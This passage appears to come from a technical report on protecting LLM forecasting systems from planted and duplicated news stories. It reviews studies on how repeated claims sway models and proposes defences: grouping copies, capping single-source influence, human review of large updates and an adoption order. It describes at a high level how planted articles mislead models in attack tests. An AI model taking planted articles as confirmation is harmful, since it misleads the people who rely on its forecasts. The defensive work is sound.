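*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open models on conflicting facts from a government source and social media accounts. When two accounts each had their own copy of a claim, the models' answers shifted towards it by an average of 34 percentage points. When the prompt showed the claim once, with both accounts named above it, the shift was 6 points. Repeating one account's claim had nearly as much effect as adding a second account. This supports the earlier advice to show copies of a story as one entry, with the sources listed beside it.

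Telling the models that repetition should not matter helped, but usually not enough. For one small model, Schuster and colleagues then combined further training with a prompt about credibility, which reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

Grouping articles by source can also introduce errors. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), four small models received the same words in the same order, divided into different numbers of records. Splitting one source into several records increased its influence by 10 to 33 points, and merging four independent sources into one record reduced their influence by 9 to 32 points. A program that merges independent articles by mistake will therefore make the system under-update on real confirmation. This mistake is hard to rule out from the text alone, because two articles can read the same whether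 or not they share a source.

Treating copies as independent can make uncertainty ranges much less reliable. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), 16 reports came from a single origin. A formula's uncertainty ranges contained the true value 40% of the time when it treated the reports as independent, and 86% of the time when it accounted for their common origin.

Showing the model source labels or asking it to rate its sources helps much less. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), showing the labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another. In *ConflictScore* (2026), first having a model rate each document's trustworthiness raised a score from 85.03 to 85.19.

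Confirmation is most useful when it comes from a source in a position to know. Ten news sites may repeat a planted story that talks were extended, but the foreign ministry's own website can show whether they were. In the attack tests, the extra searches by *AIA Forecaster*'s supervisor did not provide this check, because they often returned the same false article.

### Other proposals

Zhang and Stadie propose discounting events that rest on a single source, but they did not test this discount. A developer could cap the likelihood ratio that one source can contribute. If someone plants a false report in a fraction *f* of the cases that have no genuine report, the likelihood ratio of any report is at most 1/*f*, even if every true event produces a genuine report. If *f* is one in ten, the cap is 10, and one source can raise a 20% forecast to at most 71%. If *f* is one in 1,000, the cap is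 1,000, which is almost no limit. A tight cap is justified only where planted stories are common, and nobody has measured how common they are. The system should lift the cap once the responsible institution confirms the event.

**Wider uncertainty when sources conflict.** Models seldom express this uncertainty unprompted. When Schuster and colleagues offered "Can't be answered" as an option, eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, although they had no way to resolve the conflict. The program around the model can express the uncertainty for it. If a report of extended talks is 60% likely to be true, the system can show the forecast as "30% now, 43% if confirmed, 11% if denied". The system should not move every disputed forecast towards 50%, because an attacker could then raise a 5% forecast just by creating a dispute.

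A large gap between the forecast and a busy market's price is a good reason to look for a false article, but agreement is only weak evidence that the articles are true, because false news can also move the price. The fake Walmart announcement raised Litecoin's price, so a system that checked the price before Walmart's denial would have found apparent support for the announcement.

**Human review of large updates.** A human reviewer can telephone a press office to check a story, which the systems in these experiments could not do. None of these studies measured whether reviewers catch false stories that models miss. To speed up review, the system should show the story's earliest source, any official response, and the forecast with and without the story. Reviewing only the largest tenth of updates, measured in log odds, keeps the workload manageable, but an attacker who wants a small change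 could stay below that threshold.

### An order of adoption

No experiment has compared complete sets of protections. The order below starts with measures that cost little genuine news.

| Step | System that owns its archive | System that searches the open web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extract visible text and keep tools away from the model that reads it | The same |
| 2 | Group copies of a story and show each claim once | The same |
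| 3 | Collect articles from verified feeds | Check domains and look up official sources for decisive claims |
| 4 | Rerun large updates without the story that caused them, and seek confirmation if the forecast changes | The same |
| 5 | Send costly decisions that rest on one unconfirmed story to a person | The same |
| 6 | Partition the archive, keeping copies of a story together, and take the median | Try separate domains for each run, and take the median |
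| 7 | Use the judge to delete passages only on questions likely to be attacked | The same |

Steps 1 to 3 should help even if nobody attacks the system, because copied stories and unclear sources also cause ordinary forecasting errors. Step 4 focuses the checking on articles that change a forecast. It can miss a planted story when several false articles support one another, because removing one leaves the rest in place. The system should therefore remove the whole group together.

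The last two steps lose more genuine news than the others. Before adopting either, the developer should run the attack test from the previous section with and without that step, including the test's genuine reports of decisive events. The step may be worth using if the system's forecasts still move most of the way on those reports. If they barely move, the developer should reserve the step for questions where believing a planted story would do more harm than missing a genuine one.
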